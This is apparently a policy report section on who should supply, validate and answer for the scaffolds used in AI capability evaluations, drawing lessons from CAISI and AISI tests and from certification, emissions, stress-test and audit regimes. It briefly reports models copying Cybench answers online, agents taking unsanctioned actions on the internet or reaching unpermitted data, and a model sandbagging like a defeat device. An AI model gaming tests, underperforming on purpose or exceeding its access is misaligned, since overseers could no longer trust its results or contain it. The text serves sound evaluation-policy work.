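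The drawback of a shared scaffold is that a single bug can lower every evaluator's scores at once. One correction fixes the tool for everyone, but it doesn't fix results already published. If a bug had cut long runs short for six months, every evaluator would have to work out which of its low scores to withdraw, and some of the models would already be on sale. The maintainer therefore needs a way to warn users, and evaluators need to record which version they ran.

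Developers can also train their models for a public scaffold. In a capability test, the danger is training that lowers the score, because the model would look safe in the official test but might do better elsewhere. To limit this, a public body can publish the general framework and keep the prompts and control loops for its most important tests private. Outsiders couldn't rerun those tests, so the body would lose some of the comparability that justified a shared tool.

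### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has used Inspect to test models without their developers' help. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI (2026) ran the model on rented processors and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier.

In its agent tests, CAISI gave every model the same scaffold, Inspect's standard ReAct agent, and the same token budgets. The budget was 1 million tokens for hacking exercises and for PortBench, a private programming test, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI counts tokens with its own weighting, so these budgets aren't directly comparable with the much larger ones in AISI's tests.

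DeepSeek's own figures make the model look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI included several that DeepSeek hadn't reported, and DeepSeek's model did worse on some of them. CAISI had committed to its list before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the tests that made the model look worst.

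The scaffold could still account for part of the gap. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and budget. DeepSeek could reasonably object if a simple agent held its model back more than it held back the American ones. This objection is plausible because Qwen's score on GameLogicBench depended heavily on which coding scaffold it ran in.

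CAISI's method gives a rough idea of how large that effect would have to be. It treats models like students sitting an exam, and estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ from

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then converts ability to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. A model that solves half of a set of tasks would solve 75% of them if it were 200 points stronger. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so a better scaffold would have to triple DeepSeek's odds of success to match Opus's score. Scaffolds have produced effects that large on single benchmarks. But the agent tests covered only two of CAISI's five equally weighted subjects, and a better scaffold would probably have raised Opus's score as well. The scaffold might therefore explain some of the eight-month gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

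CAISI checked its set-up for faults. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This is good evidence that CAISI was running the model properly, but little evidence about the scaffold, because answering a science question doesn't require an agent. Reproducing DeepSeek's reported score on a programming test would have been a better check.

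The eight-month figure can be used to compare the models, since CAISI gave them all the same agent and budget. It doesn't reliably show how soon criminals will be able to do with a free Chinese model what they can do with an American one, because anyone can download the weights and build a better scaffold.

CAISI needed no special legal power for this work, and a university with enough money could have done it. AISI also tests downloadable models on its cyber ranges. A public body's status matters more for closed models, because a power like the one in Article 92 of the EU's AI Act may be the only way to test a model if its developer refuses access.

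### Independence from companies and from politics

AISI argues that independent evaluators have legitimacy because they have no conflict of interest, including when they decide which risks to test for. Private evaluators don't fully meet that standard because, as Thurnherr and colleagues point out, they may depend on steady work from the companies they assess, which gives them a reason to keep those companies happy. A tax-funded body doesn't need developers' money, although it may still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

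But governments have interests too. According to NIST, CAISI's duties include representing American interests abroad and working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. CAISI doesn't gain from the release of any one model, but the U.S. government cares whether American models beat Chinese ones.

That interest was already visible in September 2025, when CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* (Werner, 2025) describes the work as part of President Trump's AI Action Plan. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to TechRepublic's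 *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Tests in those subjects often use agents, so the choice of scaffold could most easily skew the results there.

CAISI has published findings unfavourable to American models, which is some evidence against political bias. In 2026, it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Its staff also reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and caught two American models copying answers that would otherwise have earned them credit. GPT-5 had looked up solutions online three times and OpenAI's o3 once, NIST reports. The staff found no such cases among the other models they checked, including two versions of DeepSeek's R1.

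Openness protects an evaluation from political pressure better than the evaluator's good intentions do. DeepSeek's weights, Inspect's standard agent and several of CAISI's benchmarks are public, so a sceptic can rerun much of the 2026 comparison with a different scaffold. Nobody outside CAISI can do that with PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train on it.

### Classified knowledge

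A government may know which tools a hostile group uses, how many people it employs and where its attacks usually fail. Evaluators could build that knowledge into a scaffold by giving the model the same tools, writing prompts that match the group's skill and setting a budget that matches its resources. AISI says that detailed work on how AI could lead to harm often needs highly sensitive information about attackers, and that state-backed evaluators are better placed to use it. CAISI's mandate includes developing evaluation methods with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

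Thurnherr and colleagues agree that private organisations would find it hard to do much of this work with classified material, and impossible with the most sensitive material. But they caution against overestimating how often tests need classified material. For example, an evaluator can learn a lot about biological risk without it by checking how well a model troubleshoots ordinary laboratory methods.

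A scaffold built on classified knowledge can't also be the free tool that everyone shares. The public would have to trust the government's account of how strong the scaffold was, and other evaluators couldn't check it for faults. In AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should state clearly what a test was for and how they ran it, and withhold only sensitive details such as dangerous datasets and ways around safeguards. A government with a secret scaffold could partly address these problems in the same way, by publishing the budget, the number of attempts and the type of attacker while withholding the attack tools.

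Classified knowledge is therefore a good reason for a public body to run some tests itself, or to have cleared contractors help, but it is not a reason for everyone to use the government's scaffold.

### Why minimum standards go out of date

A minimum standard could stop a developer or an evaluator from relying on a hopelessly weak scaffold. The difficulty is writing one that lasts. Suppose a regulator fixed a minimum token budget and revised it every two years. METR's estimate is that the length of task models can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If that continued, tasks at the limit of a model's ability would become

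2^(730/131) ≈ 48

times longer between revisions. Using AISI's finding that the tokens a task needs grow with human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, the minimum would have to rise between 15-fold and 48-fold over the same two years to keep up. A budget that was generous at first would soon cut off the tasks that mattered most.

A rule can avoid specific numbers by asking for "state-of-the-art" elicitation, as the EU Code does, but then people can argue about whether a given scaffold qualifies. A rule could instead require a scaffold to perform at least as well as the latest version of a public reference scaffold on a set of practice tasks. The standard would then rise whenever engineers improved the reference. But this would give the reference's maintainers unusual power, since a software update could suddenly make a compliant test non-compliant. The regulator would need to announce versions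 in advance and let evaluators finish tests they had already started.

Public bodies haven't yet agreed on what a minimum for agents should contain. CAISI's draft NIST AI 800-2 concerns automated benchmarks, and the International Network's first guide did not cover agents. After their July meeting in Seoul, the Network's members planned to work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

Public bodies may also lack the staff to keep a standard current. Thurnherr and colleagues note that government agencies tend to spend cautiously and build new skills slowly, while start-ups often attract the specialists. France's evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision a test will inform and the result that would change it, and to start with light tests. A small public body might therefore adopt AISI's tools and pay contractors for the rest.

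### The set-up error in Zero Energy

AISI has more staff and experience than most public bodies, yet it made a significant mistake in its best-known test of 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the new Zero Energy range was supposed to show whether a model could find its own way through a company network in which nobody had planted a weakness. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

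Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, before OpenAI released it. The models started on a machine with no login credentials for the company's network and had to gain administrative control of its research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

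A configuration mistake made the task easier than AISI had intended by letting the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI considers this equivalent to starting with a foothold inside the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). This mistake was in the environment, but the same people could also make one in the scaffold.

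Repeating the test couldn't have exposed the mistake, because another run would have started from the same wrong position. Twelve successes out of 12 are strong evidence only that luck wasn't responsible. If the true success rate were p, the chance of that result would be p¹², which is below 5% when p is under about 78%.

Some of AISI's conclusions still hold. The models took over a hardened network from a starting point that a real attacker might obtain in some other way, and they did original security research to do it. The ranking of the three models also holds, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with the extra access. But the test can't settle the claim that the Astra models could have broken in from outside.

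The test may also have understated what the models can do. AISI says that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results, and that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A weak scaffold wouldn't cancel out the extra access, because a better one might let Sol finish from inside the network but wouldn't show whether Astra could get in from outside.

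A lot depended on the result. AISI said it supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical for cyber ability, and the NCSC then published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### Who checks the public tester

To its credit, AISI disclosed the Zero Energy mistake itself and explained how it affected the conclusions. But readers had to rely on AISI both to find the mistake and to judge how much it mattered.

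The other organisations involved weren't ideal checkers. The NCSC reviewed the design, but a sound design doesn't guarantee that every machine is configured correctly. It also later issued the warning, so it both reviewed the test and used its result. SpecterOps (2026) announced on 5 November, five days before the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra began, that it had joined OpenAI's partner network. There is no sign that this influenced the range, which took five months to design, build and secure. Still, a public body that depends on contractors can be exposed to their commercial ties even if it has none of its own.

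AISI also looks for faults in its own systems. It had AI agents and human experts attack its research platform, and they found a mistake that let an agent reach data it had no permission to see. AISI has since fixed it. The project used less than £1,000 of tokens, so cost is not a good reason to skip such checks. But AISI decides what its staff examine and what they publish.

After its July incident, in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. METR is well qualified, though it has some connection to AISI because it runs its own tests on AISI's software. A review after an incident also comes too late to correct a result before people act on it.

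OpenAI said it would review its procedures for third-party testing, including how it handles requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run, according to CyberScoop. In an earlier incident, on 29 July, a misconfigured test run with Irregular let OpenAI's models reach the internet and exploit a real domain. Private evaluators make these mistakes too, so a developer has good reason to ask how any evaluator will contain its model. But it shouldn't be able to veto how hard a government tests the model, because it could use safety concerns to weaken the test.

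Another public body would make a better checker. If CAISI's engineers rebuilt part of Zero Energy from its written design, their copy probably wouldn't contain the same configuration mistake, and the models would behave differently in it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, repeating all 12 runs would cost about $2,000. It would be harder to get both governments to share a sensitive range and to get OpenAI to give a second team the model without its safeguards. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside the network and from a foothold inside it. A second team could confirm before the first run that the outside starting point really is outside the network.

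## Who sets test conditions in other fields

IT security certification, vehicle emissions testing, bank stress tests, financial audits and accredited laboratories have had decades to work out who should set test conditions. Each field divides the work differently, and all have had public failures. Their closest equivalents to a scaffold are the equipment, procedures and settings that can change a result even when the product, bank or accounts under test stay the same.

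### IT security certification

The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Government agencies from twelve countries contributed to the current version. Its rulebook for testers, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), defines four roles:

- The sponsor requests the evaluation and makes sure the evaluator gets the necessary evidence.
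- The developer makes the product and provides that evidence.
- The evaluator, in practice a specialist laboratory, runs the tests and reaches a verdict.
- The evaluation authority runs the scheme, monitors the evaluator and issues the certificate.

Different organisations must fill these roles, except that the developer can also be the sponsor.

A document called the security target describes what the product claims to protect and in which configuration. The developer runs its own functional tests of the product against this document. At most assurance levels, it must then give the laboratory "an equivalent set of resources" to those it used in its tests, which may include special equipment and access to its test environment. The resources may differ only in ways that don't affect the results, and the laboratory must check this for itself.

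The EU's Code of Practice for AI has no such rule. If it did, a developer that tested its model in a scaffold with compaction would have to give the outside evaluator that scaffold, or another that produced the same scores.

The laboratory reruns a sample of the developer's tests to check the reported results. If a result differs and the developer can't explain why, the laboratory may need to enlarge the sample. It also writes its own tests, concentrating on functions that are important for security, complicated, unusual or lightly tested by the developer. It must record these tests in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat them. The laboratory is also responsible for calibrating any test equipment, including equipment borrowed from the developer.

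The laboratory then plays the attacker. It searches public sources and the developer's design documents for possible weaknesses, ranks them and tries to exploit them. The rules set the strength of the imagined attacker in advance, at one of four levels: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High. The level of an attack depends on how much time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. If the imagined attacker is Basic and the laboratory finds a weakness that only a stronger attacker could exploit, the product still passes, but the laboratory reports the weakness as a "residual vulnerability".

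AI evaluators could copy this almost directly. A report could say that a model stays below the danger threshold for an amateur and list a skilled team's higher score as a residual risk. A developer could then no longer read "below the threshold" as applying to everyone.

The rules also deal with faults more explicitly than AI contracts seem to. When a product fails, the laboratory must write a report that gives the severity of the problem, names the organisation responsible for resolving it and recommends a timetable. Common Criteria's framework for new evaluation methods requires whoever writes one to specify the input needed from the developer, the types of tools, the skills the evaluator needs and the criteria for passing. The equivalent international standard, ISO (2022), includes a clause on who is responsible for the method. The scheme also collects reported errors and publishes corrections,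 most recently in Common Criteria (2025).

Even so, laboratories have missed serious flaws. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues showed that certified chips from the German company Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys for years, so Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab found another flaw in Infineon's software, which evaluators had missed for 14 years in about 80 evaluations at the highest levels.

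Eighty passes would be overwhelming evidence if each evaluation had an independent chance of catching the flaw. If each had only a 10% chance, the probability that all 80 would miss it is

0.9⁸⁰ ≈ 0.02%

The more likely explanation is that the evaluations shared a blind spot. AI evaluators who all run similar scaffolds could share one too.

The scheme's member governments had already limited automatic recognition in 2014, mostly to certificates for products tested against jointly written requirements or at lower assurance levels. One reason was that results from different laboratories were hard to compare.

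### Vehicle emissions

Before a carmaker can sell a new type of car in Europe, a national authority has to approve it. Under the system used until 2017, a car ran on rollers in a laboratory for about 20 minutes while a driver followed a pattern of speeds set by law. A testing company that the carmaker chose and paid ran or witnessed the test, often in the carmaker's laboratory.

The carmaker also supplied an important setting. On a real road, air and tyres slow a car down, so the rollers have to resist by the same amount. The standard formula for this resistance, called road load, is

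F = f₀ + f₁v + f₂v²

where v is the car's speed. To find the three constants, engineers drive the car up to speed on a track, put it in neutral and measure how quickly it slows. If the constants are too low, the engine has less work to do in the laboratory, and the car seems to use less fuel than it really does.

Road load resembles a scaffold setting in that it is a legitimate input, the maker is best placed to measure it, and an outsider can't tell from the final result whether it is wrong. In 2014, Hyundai and Kia agreed to pay a $100 million penalty in the United States over fuel economy figures for about 1.2 million vehicles. Regulators said the companies had used favourable results from their track tests instead of averaging a large number of them.

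Volkswagen cheated more directly, using software in its diesel cars that is legally known as a defeat device. The software monitored steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. When the readings matched a laboratory test, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road, it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

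The laboratories measured Volkswagen's diesel emissions correctly, and repeating the test would have produced the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by changing the test conditions. In a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, they put portable equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the emissions limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within it. Volkswagen gave regulators technical excuses for more than a year before admitting in September 2015 that it had installed a defeat device. About 11 million cars worldwide had the defeat software.

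Sandbagging by an AI model would resemble the Volkswagen case but would be harder to catch. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, so investigators could look for code and emails, whereas a model might learn to sandbag in training without anyone intending it. Investigators could also find out which signals Volkswagen's software used to recognise a test, but nobody can yet list all the signals a model might use.

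Europe responded with a longer and faster laboratory test, which it began phasing in in 2017 with stricter rules for measuring road load. It also added tests on public roads. Traffic and weather vary, so software can't easily recognise a road test from a fixed pattern of speeds. Portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory, and the first version of the rule let a car emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. For diesel cars with a limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, that meant

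2.1 × 80 = 168 milligrams per kilometre

By 2020, the multiplier for new types of car had fallen to 1.43. This margin favours the carmaker, because a car can exceed the laboratory limit on the road and still pass. The safety margin in the EU's AI Code instead works against the developer. That is the better choice for dangerous capability evaluations, because weak elicitation makes the score too low much more often than too high.

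Carmakers must now also tell the authorities about software strategies that change how emission controls work. Since September 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale and impose fines of up to €30,000 per car. Carmakers are still responsible for supplying accurate inputs, but outsiders have more ways to check them.

The new laboratory test also gave carmakers a reason to inflate their carbon dioxide results, which would help set the starting point for later targets. A high reading could make those targets easier to meet. In 2018, the Commission reported evidence that some carmakers were doing this, for example by starting tests with a drained battery. AI developers could face a similar temptation under the Code's exemption for models that score no higher than an earlier safe model, because a high score for the earlier model makes it easier for the new one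 to qualify. Whoever checks a scaffold should therefore look for settings that raise scores as well as those that lower them.

### Bank stress tests

A bank stress test estimates how much money a bank would lose in a severe recession. The United States and the European Union have different parties run the models that predict these losses.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve (the Fed) does it. Banks supply detailed data about their loans and trading, and the Fed writes the scenario and runs its own models. The test covers banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, including the American holding companies of foreign banks, according to the Federal Reserve (2026) methodology. The result determines how much extra capital each bank must hold:

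buffer = max(2.5%, fall in capital ratio + planned dividends)

The Fed calculates a bank's buffer by adding two figures: the fall from the bank's starting capital ratio to the lowest ratio the models project, and one year of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio is projected to fall from 12% to 8.5%, and it plans dividends worth 0.5%, the buffer is 4%. A bank can't get a smaller buffer by choosing a model that projects smaller losses, but if the Fed's model overstates its losses, the bank still has to hold the extra capital.

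For years the Fed didn't fully disclose the models it used in bank stress tests, and banks complained that they couldn't understand or challenge the results. In December 2024, the Fed said it would revise the tests, and industry groups sued it the same month. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, later said she was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

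In November 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) invited public comment on its models and proposed making such disclosure a permanent part of its rules. According to an October memo from the Federal Reserve (2025), the published documents would generally contain every model's equations, variables and coefficients, its assumptions and limitations, the reasons for modelling decisions, and the alternatives. A scaffold report with the same contents would list the other scaffolds the engineers tried and explain why they rejected them, information that AI developers rarely disclose.

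The Fed also avoided setting new requirements with models that were still under review. It ran the 2026 test with the 2025 models, with a few exceptions. In February, the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that it would keep existing buffers until 2027. Bowman said waiting would let the Fed correct any deficiencies that public comments revealed.

On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to its stress tests for banks by a vote of 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article by 鲍 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the changes. Every year the Fed will ask for comments on its scenarios and on any major changes to its models. Banks with large trading operations will face two sets of market shocks, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028, the Fed will average each bank's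 results over two years.

The Fed expects the changes to cut the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements by about half, and simple arithmetic shows why averaging could do this. If xₜ is a bank's result in year t, the averaged result changes from one year to the next by

(xₜ + xₜ₋₁)/2 − (xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂)/2 = (xₜ − xₜ₋₂)/2

Without averaging, the change is xₜ − xₜ₋₁. If the results vary independently and by similar amounts each year, the averaged change is typically half as large.

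Averaging two years' results would be a mistake for AI models, though it makes some sense for a bank, whose business usually changes little in a year. If last year's model scored 30% on a set of dangerous tasks and this year's scores 60%, the 45% average would hide that the new model had crossed a 50% threshold. Counting the worse of two shocks is a much better idea to borrow, since it resembles running two scaffolds and reporting the higher score.

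Michael Barr, the Fed governor who voted against the changes, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient. For example, banks could study the published models and buy assets whose risks the models underestimate, much as developers could train for a published scaffold. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, thinks the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it more flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

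In the EU's bank stress test, normally held every two years, banks run their own models. The European Banking Authority publishes a common method, and all banks use the same scenario. Supervisors compare each bank's estimates with their own and with those of similar banks, and can make a bank revise figures that look too optimistic. Using their own models lets banks apply what they know about their loans, but it also gives them a reason to choose assumptions that lower their projected losses, and supervisors may not catch every one.

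The worst failure of the early European stress tests came more from the common method than from the banks' models. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed in July 2011 and needed a government rescue in October. The test had measured whether banks had enough capital, but Dexia's immediate problem was that it could no longer borrow the short-term money it depended on. In 2014, before the European Central Bank took over supervision of the largest euro-area banks, supervisors checked the value of those banks' assets and then ran the stress test. This improved the inputs, but checking inputs in 2011 would not have made the test measure whether a bank could keep borrowing.

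### Financial audit

In a financial audit, a company's management prepares the accounts and an outside firm judges whether they are reliable. Under ISA 210, one of the International Standards on Auditing used in many countries, an auditor can accept a job only if management accepts responsibility for the accounts and for giving the auditor all relevant information, anything further the auditor requests, and unrestricted access to staff. If management imposes limits that would prevent the auditor from forming an opinion, the auditor must normally turn the job down.

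ISA 500 makes the auditor responsible for designing the audit procedures and for checking that information from the company is reliable enough for the audit. The auditor can use the company's records, but is still responsible for a wrong opinion based on them if a reasonable check would have exposed the problem.

Auditors aim for "reasonable assurance", which ISA 200 describes as a high level of assurance but not an absolute one. They often think about the remaining risk as

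audit risk = risk of serious misstatement × detection risk

where detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss a misstatement that exists. Say an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that the accounts contain a serious misstatement and wants at most a 5% chance of missing one. The detection risk can then be no higher than about 17%. If the company has poor internal controls and the first figure rises to 60%, the detection risk has to fall to about 8%, which requires much more testing. An AI evaluator could follow the same logic and work hardest on its own scaffold when the developer's elicitation looks careless.

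The auditor decides what the opinion says. Management can point out factual errors but has no right to approve the wording. If important records are missing, the auditor can qualify the opinion or decline to give one. AI evaluators have less freedom. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator that couldn't get a working scaffold in time might also feel obliged to publish a low score with caveats, rather than honestly conclude that it couldn't tell how capable the model was.

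These standards haven't prevented scandals. Brundage and colleagues describe how the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit. Andersen had a strong reason to keep its client happy and ended up auditing work it had helped design. An AI evaluator would be in the same position if a developer paid it to improve a scaffold and later hired it to judge whether that scaffold was strong enough.

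The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after acknowledging that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. According to press reports at the time, its auditor had for years relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of getting confirmation directly from a bank that supposedly held much of the money. An evaluator takes a similar risk when it accepts a developer's assurance that a scaffold has no hidden limits instead of running tasks to check.

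After Enron, the United States passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. But they note that PCAOB inspectors keep finding inattention to detail and box-ticking, and that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. Inspecting evaluators would probably be more reliable for catching careless scaffold work than for catching a developer that hid its best scaffold.

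### Accredited laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, covering work such as measuring lead in drinking water and checking the strength of steel. The customer sends a sample and may request a particular method. If the customer doesn't request one, the laboratory chooses. The laboratory must warn the customer if the requested method is unsuitable or out of date.

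The standard requires a laboratory to verify that it can perform an established method properly. If the laboratory invents a method, modifies one or uses one outside its intended scope, it also has to validate the method, which means showing that it suits the purpose.

This distinction fits scaffolds well. An evaluator running an unmodified public agent could verify its set-up by reproducing a known score on an agent task. An evaluator that has tuned its own scaffold needs to validate it by showing that it brings out a model's abilities at least as well as credible alternatives. An evaluator also needs to validate a public agent if it uses the agent for a purpose its makers never tested, such as setting an upper limit on what a new model can do.

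A laboratory is responsible for everything in its report except information from the customer, which it must label. If that information could affect the results, the report must include a disclaimer. The laboratory can use equipment it doesn't control, but it must make sure the equipment meets the standard. It also checks its results over time, for example by measuring reference samples and comparing results with other laboratories.

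When a laboratory discovers faulty work, it must assess how serious the fault is, including its effect on earlier results. Where necessary, it must also notify customers and recall the work. AI evaluation has no similar duty when a bug in shared software such as Inspect makes old scores too low.

Following a method perfectly doesn't help if the method measures the wrong thing. A food scandal in China in 2008, which Brundage and colleagues discuss as a lesson in food safety, is a good example. A common way to estimate the protein in milk is to measure its nitrogen and multiply:

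estimated protein = 6.38 × nitrogen

Suppliers had been watering down milk and adding melamine, an industrial chemical, to hide the dilution. Laboratories estimated protein by measuring nitrogen, and melamine is about two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so one gram of it registered as more than four grams of protein. A laboratory could run the test flawlessly and still report healthy protein levels. Thousands of babies who drank the contaminated formula were hospitalized.

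Authorities then set limits on melamine, and laboratories began testing for it directly. The accreditation rules weren't at fault. They require a laboratory to perform a test competently and to use a method that suits its stated purpose, and the nitrogen test suited unadulterated milk. A scaffold that works well with cooperative models could fail in the same way with a model that deliberately underperforms.

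### The duties in each regime

The table applies the seven duties of scaffold responsibility to the test method, equipment and settings in each field. Stress tests have two rows because the United States and the EU assign the work differently.

| Regime | Supplying | Choosing | Maintaining | Validating | Disclosing | Paying | Answering for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT security certification | Developer and laboratory | Laboratory, within a common method | Member governments for the method | Laboratory, with oversight by the authority | Laboratory to the authority | Sponsor, often the developer | Laboratory for its tests, developer for the product |
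| Vehicle emissions, EU | Carmaker for inputs, testing company or carmaker for the laboratory | Lawmakers | Lawmakers for the method | Testing company and approval authority | Carmaker to the authority | Carmaker | Carmaker for its inputs, authority for the approval |
| Bank stress test, US | Federal Reserve | Federal Reserve | Federal Reserve | Federal Reserve, with public comment | Federal Reserve | Federal Reserve for the models, banks for their data | Federal Reserve |
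| Bank stress test, EU | Banks for models, public bodies for the scenario | Banks, within a common method | Banks for models, public bodies for the method | Banks and supervisors | Banks and public bodies | Mostly banks | Banks for their estimates |
| Financial audit | Auditor for procedures, management for records | Auditor | Audit firm and standard setters | Auditor, with inspections | Auditor | Audited company | Auditor for the opinion, management for the accounts |
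| Accredited laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory or customer | Laboratory | Laboratory, with checks by an accreditation body | Laboratory | Customer | Laboratory, except for the customer's information |

The company under test usually pays for the test and supplies something that affects the result, but it never has complete control over the conditions. Even in the EU stress test, where banks have the most freedom, public bodies set the scenario and the common method and can challenge the banks' estimates. A rule that required AI evaluators to use only the developer's scaffold and settings would give developers more control than companies have in any of these regimes.

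The regimes differ in how large a role they give public bodies. In a review of nine auditing regimes cited by Thurnherr and colleagues, Stein and colleagues (2024) found that governments, or private firms they appoint, tend to be more involved where the risks are high and the information is sensitive. Stein and colleagues also warn that too much government involvement can make a regime less efficient. Tests for cyberattack and bioweapons abilities involve high risks and sensitive information, so this pattern supports a substantial public role, though it doesn't show that the public body should write the scaffold.

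### Where the analogy breaks down

Most of these tests compare an item with a specification, such as an emissions limit for a car or a written list of requirements for a firewall. A laboratory can check every requirement on such a list, but a dangerous capability evaluation has no equivalent list because the aim is to find the most a model can do.

Firewall and AI developers also have different incentives to investigate faulty test equipment. If a laboratory's faulty cable makes a firewall fail a functional test, the firewall's developer will complain, and someone will find the cable. An AI developer has much less reason to investigate when a faulty scaffold makes its model fail a hacking task, because the failure makes the model look safer. The closest parallel is the Common Criteria's vulnerability analysis, where a poor attack tool also makes a product look secure. AI evaluators can therefore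 learn more from how laboratories imitate attackers than from how they check ordinary functions.

Methods in the older fields change slowly. The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria methodology was its first major revision since 2017. Transition dates listed by atsec (2024), a testing laboratory, let some new evaluations rely on the previous edition's requirements until the end of 2027, about five years after the new edition appeared. At the pace METR estimates, the length of task that models can complete would double about 14 times in five years, so a fixed scaffold would be outdated long before such a transition ended.

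Frontier models are also less stable than the products tested in other fields. Common Criteria laboratories check that the product's unique reference matches the one in the security target, then install the product in a known state. Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies sometimes change a model during an evaluation, or swap in a weaker or compressed version when their servers are overloaded, without telling the evaluator. New reasoning settings can break a scaffold without warning, and some interface bugs appear only after hours of testing. An evaluator that can't confirm which model it is testing will struggle to tell whether a problem comes from its scaffold.

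AI evaluators' short testing windows make this worse. Brundage and colleagues point out that certification in aviation and nuclear safety takes months, and that AI evaluators have a fraction of the developers' computing power, staff and specialised tools.

Testers in most older fields depend less on the maker's knowledge than AI evaluators do. The West Virginia researchers needed no help from Volkswagen to drive its cars and measure the exhaust. An AI evaluator may need the developer to explain the model's tool formats, remove its refusals and fix its interface. Auditors are the closest match because they can't work without the company's records, and they are also the group with a poor history of detecting fraud.

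A regulator can come to depend on a manufacturer even where safety rules are strict. Brundage and colleagues recount how America's aviation regulator gradually delegated more of its work to Boeing, until the company was certifying 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems in 2020. An AI regulator with too few engineers could become dependent in the same way if it relied on developers' scaffolds for a few urgent tests and never developed the skill to replace them.

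### Lessons that still apply

The Common Criteria's rule on equivalent resources would work well for AI because it doesn't name any particular technology. As developers improve the scaffolds they use in their own tests, they would have to give evaluators equally good ones. However, a developer could meet the rule by testing with a poor scaffold and sharing it, so the rule needs to be combined with the laboratory's right to design its own tests.

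Those tests should differ from the developer's in ways that matter, as the road tests of Volkswagen's cars did. Evaluators can use a different scaffold and vary their private prompts and tasks between tests, as road conditions vary between drives.

Under the rules for auditors and laboratories, a tester can borrow equipment and records and still be responsible for its conclusion. This makes sense for AI as long as the evaluator is free to check what it borrows and to decline to give an opinion. If a developer withholds the scaffold's hidden instructions or allows only three days for testing, holding the evaluator fully responsible would be unfair and would probably discourage good evaluators from taking the work.

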